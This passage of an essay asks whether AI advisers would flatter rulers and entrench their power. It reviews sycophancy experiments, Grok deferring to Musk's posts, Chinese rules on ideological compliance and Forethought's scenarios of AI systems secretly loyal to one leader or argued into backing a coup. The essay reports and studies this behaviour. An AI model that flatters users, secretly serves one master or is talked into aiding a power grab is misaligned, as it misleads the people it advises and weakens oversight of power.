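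Tom Davidson accepts part of this in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He thinks people willing to seize power are probably worse than average, and may be vengeful or sadistic. But some behave badly only because it helps them, and might act more morally once their power was secure.

No ruler has ever been that secure, so history cannot settle the matter. The nearest comparison, Leopold II of Belgium, is discouraging. He had to work with a parliament at home and treated Belgians tolerably. In the Congo, which he ruled as his own property until 1908, his agents used murder and mutilation to make people collect rubber. The optimists can reply that Leopold wanted the rubber, and that a ruler with advanced AI would want nothing from his subjects.

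But a ruler who needs nothing from other people has little reason to listen to them. James I, Louis XIV and Gorbachev each gave way when they wanted something from people they did not control, and perfect security would remove that pressure. A ruler might also refuse to have an honest adviser. And if he once told his AI system to soften its criticism, he would not know what he was no longer hearing, even if he remembered giving the order.

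Bentham's Bulldog has less faith in the person in charge. He expects that if AI systems told people that the suffering of wild animals mattered enormously, most would ignore them, because people seldom defer to experts on moral questions. He would therefore have humanity hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that weigh moral arguments and change their own priorities in response. First he would want strong evidence that the systems were not scheming, were good at philosophy and were not inclined to lock in their current values. He would also test them on smaller tasks, such as running a company. To stop one government or company from building a system that served only its builder, he suggests an international project, or several different AI systems that would have to agree.

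If he is right that people ignore moral advice, an honest adviser would not be enough to improve a ruler. But the people who now hold power would have to agree to the handover, and few rulers have given up power because someone else was wiser. It would also be hard to tell whether the systems were good at philosophy. He suggests surveying professional philosophers, but they disagree about most of the relevant questions.

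### Flattery that nobody asked for

Existing models flatter people without being told to. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling people what pleases them instead of what is true. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done. The models endorsed the user's actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. The tests included 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all chosen because readers had voted that the writer was. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these posts.

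Cheng and her colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each described a quarrel from their own lives to a model, which was set either to flatter or not to, and discussed it over eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, people who got the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others, and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. In another experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a person made no significant difference. According to Fortune (2026), participants rated flattering and unflattering answers as about equally objective, so they may not have noticed the flattery.

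This is good evidence for the third premise, but it has limits. Everyone in the conversation experiment talked to one version or the other, so the honest version may have caused part of the gap by making people humbler, which would mean that honest advice works too. The researchers measured what people intended to do, right after a single conversation about a fairly minor quarrel. A ruler's convictions about his own state are probably firmer, so flattery would strengthen them less.

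*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), another experiment, by contrast reports "depolarizing effects" from talking to a sycophantic model. It first confirmed that an ordinary model was measurably sycophantic, then tested whether talking to it pushed people further in the direction they already leaned. One possible explanation for the result is that even an agreeable model mentions things a person had not considered.

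Models have improved a good deal since GPT-4o, and the simplest tests for sycophancy now rarely detect it. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that recent models scored zero for sycophancy in 22 of 24 comparisons on such tests, which check, for example, whether a model keeps to a correct answer when the user objects. Yet one of these models accepted the poster's slant in half of a very small sample of posts from the same forum.

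*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models on 390 scenarios in which a simulated user presses for agreement over five messages. In one, a user anxious about a performance review wants help to justify manipulating test data. The share of scenarios in which a model gave way or flattered the user ranged from 26 per cent for Grok 4.6 to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In 94 per cent of these cases, the model first failed after its first reply, so a single-question test would have missed the failure. The researchers chose difficult scenarios, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

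Pulipaka and colleagues then told the models to put accuracy first. The failure rate fell from 27 to 3 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, and from 64 to 7 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models also became colder towards upset users, although a more careful instruction mostly avoided this. So the optimists are wrong about current models, which flatter people without being asked. But rulers can get most of the candour they want with a short instruction, and can presumably get praise just as easily.

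### Courtiers and models compared

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) points out that a human sycophant wants something, such as a promotion, whereas a model agrees because of how its developers built and trained it. Frightened courtiers may become frank if the ruler stops punishing people. To become frank, a model needs new instructions or more training, which only whoever controls it can provide, and can provide easily.

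Du and colleagues also observe that models mostly wait for a user to state a view and then agree with it, while a skilled courtier raises flattering subjects himself. This passivity also limits how much good a model can do. Gorbachev's advisers sent him proposals he had not requested. A model may know far more than they did, but it may never tell a ruler about a subject he doesn't raise.

Charles I could take away Archbishop Abbot's powers but could not make him approve Sibthorpe's sermon. AI models also refuse some requests, but the people who control a model can retrain it to write what it previously refused to write.

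The archbishop's approval was worth having because he had a reputation that the king had not given him. A model's reputation is mainly for being impartial, and in one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, flattery had more effect on people who thought the adviser objective. A ruler could easily be swayed by such flattery himself. The model's approval would impress other people less once they knew he controlled it.

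Doctrine would also become much easier to produce. Stalin waited seven years for a party history he could accept, but a language model can draft a textbook in minutes and rewrite it the next day. This might weaken one cause of entrenchment, because AI systems that replaced officials trained in the old doctrine could switch to a new version overnight. But a ruler who can get a new justification for every decision need never feel that he lacks one.

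The biggest difference may be the audience. Courtiers usually flattered a ruler in front of other people, who might object or laugh. Sibthorpe's sermon was in print, so critics could answer it. Du and colleagues describe a model's flattery as a "private mirror", since normally only the user sees it. Critics then have no chance to answer it. This lack of outside criticism matters more if doctrine binds rulers and their officials more than it persuades the public, as some historical evidence suggests.

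### Who decides what the ruler reads

Niu compares AI models with Chinese court officials more directly. When the chancellor Zhao Gao called a deer a horse, officials learned that they had to agree with him to stay safe. Niu sees the same incentive in preference training, a stage of development in which people compare a model's answers and the model is rewarded for giving the kind they prefer. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree.

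The incentive is similar, but Zhao Gao knew that the animal was a deer, while people who rate answers usually do not mean to reward a falsehood. Preference training may also not be the main cause of flattery in models. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then train it on people's preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small models after each stage. On one test of social flattery, the models scored between 41 and 53 per cent after the first stage and between 75 and 84 per cent after the second. Across three tests, preference training raised the scores in only four of nine cases, by about four percentage points on average. Larger models may differ, but if these three are typical, much of the flattery comes from the examples that developers choose,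 so developers resemble Zhao Gao more than the public does.

Niu's other two cases concern what reaches the ruler. After a great rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors had palace eunuchs carry military messages to speed them up. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to decide which reports an emperor saw first, and he could not plan for a famine he had not heard about. Niu compares the eunuchs to software that searches a large archive and passes a handful of documents to an AI model. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister so that he could decide everything himself. There was far too much for one man to decide, so secretaries began to attach a draft reply to each document. Later emperors kept the sole right to approve the drafts in red ink, and they approved most of them. An official who signs an AI model's drafts is in much the same position, because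 checking a fluent draft takes far longer than accepting it.

These cases are about controlling information rather than justifying power. They suggest a different danger from the one in the three premises, which assume that the ruler stays in charge, whereas Niu fears that the ruler keeps only the title. The two dangers could occur together if a model gave a ruler excellent arguments for his opinions and also selected which facts he saw.

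Niu's statistical evidence is weaker. Between 2016 and 2024, countries with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures than one would expect from the growth of their AI industries. This may mean that their officials deal with failures out of public view, as Niu suggests, or that capable governments have fewer failures.

### Models that repeat the official view

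Under rules that took effect in August 2023, China requires companies that offer AI models to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A technical standard published in February 2024 sets out how developers should test for this. They need a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on a forbidden list, but no more than 5 per cent of those on another list, which includes questions about China's political system and history. It therefore can't simply avoid these subjects and has to give acceptable answers about them. Unlike a textbook, it can also respond to a user's own objections, though this might not make it more persuasive than the textbooks of 2004 to 2010.

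In May 2024 a research institute under China's internet regulator announced a model it had trained on Xi Jinping Thought and other official material. The model can answer questions and draft reports, so an official could use it to find the approved wording in seconds. That would mostly help junior officials, who need to avoid mistakes. Nothing public suggests that Xi consults it, but he may well read reports that officials have written with such tools and that repeat his own phrases.

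Many court theorists worked out what the ruler thought without asking him, and Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, seems to have done something similar without being ordered to. In July 2025, users asked a new version which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and found that it first searched Musk's social network, X, for his posts on the subject. The programmer Simon Willison read xAI's standing instructions to the model and found none telling it to do this. A few days later, xAI explained that the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and should match the company's or Musk's. xAI also changed the instructions. The company had reason to prefer this explanation, but Willison's finding supports it.

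That November Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball star LeBron James. Musk said people had manipulated the model into absurd praise. Grok's claim was about as believable as those that Syrians had to repeat about Hafez al-Assad. But a program repeating such a claim is not evidence of anyone's obedience, and people on X mostly laughed.

### Replacing the people who could refuse

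Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators depend on soldiers to obey orders, officials to carry them out and workers to turn up. People's reluctance to do something plainly wrong has therefore been a check on power. The paper argues that AI systems far more capable than those of 2025 could replace these people and be loyal to a single person. The head of an AI company might even make its systems secretly loyal to him and have them build that loyalty into every later generation, including the systems an army buys.

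An obedient machine would never join a revolution of the kind Kuran described, however many people had already joined. A ruler with a workforce of such machines could also stop worrying about what his officials believed, so he would lose his main reason for producing official doctrine. He might still want the doctrine for himself, if Barker is right that rulers are their own most important audience.

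The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), doubts that governments would deploy AI systems that could refuse the way some people have. His examples of such people include Edward Snowden, who revealed secret American surveillance, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming missiles to be false. Barak suggests requiring every AI system in government to put the constitution and other laws ahead of its instructions, and keeping people involved in the most dangerous decisions.

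Some AI developers have written down when their models should refuse. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that people seizing power have historically needed. Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, it should consider whether people are gaining power fairly, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. OpenAI's Model Spec, which publicly describes how the company's models should behave, said in 2025 that nobody should use them to undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life. Since October 2026, the document has been based on faithfulness to human intent within firm limits that OpenAI sets, and has listed human agency among its other values.

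Forethought had recommended rules of this kind. They are better than none, but they state what a company intends, and training does not always produce it. Anthropic's constitution covers only the models the company offers for general use. It also tells Claude not to resist legitimate correction or retraining by the company, so Claude's refusals last only as long as the people in charge of Anthropic want them to.

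Governments can put pressure on those people. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of Claude. The company's managers refused to give up its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers so that no single company controls too much of it. That is a sensible precaution against a disloyal company, but it also lets a government turn to whichever supplier is most obliging.

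A model that refuses illegitimate orders has to identify them, and a clever argument might mislead it. Forethought warns that military leaders could use AI to write justifications good enough to persuade other AI systems to support a coup. Schmitt's defence of the killings of June 1934 was a justification of this kind. Rulers have commissioned such arguments to persuade bishops, judges and party members, and may soon want them to persuade AI systems.
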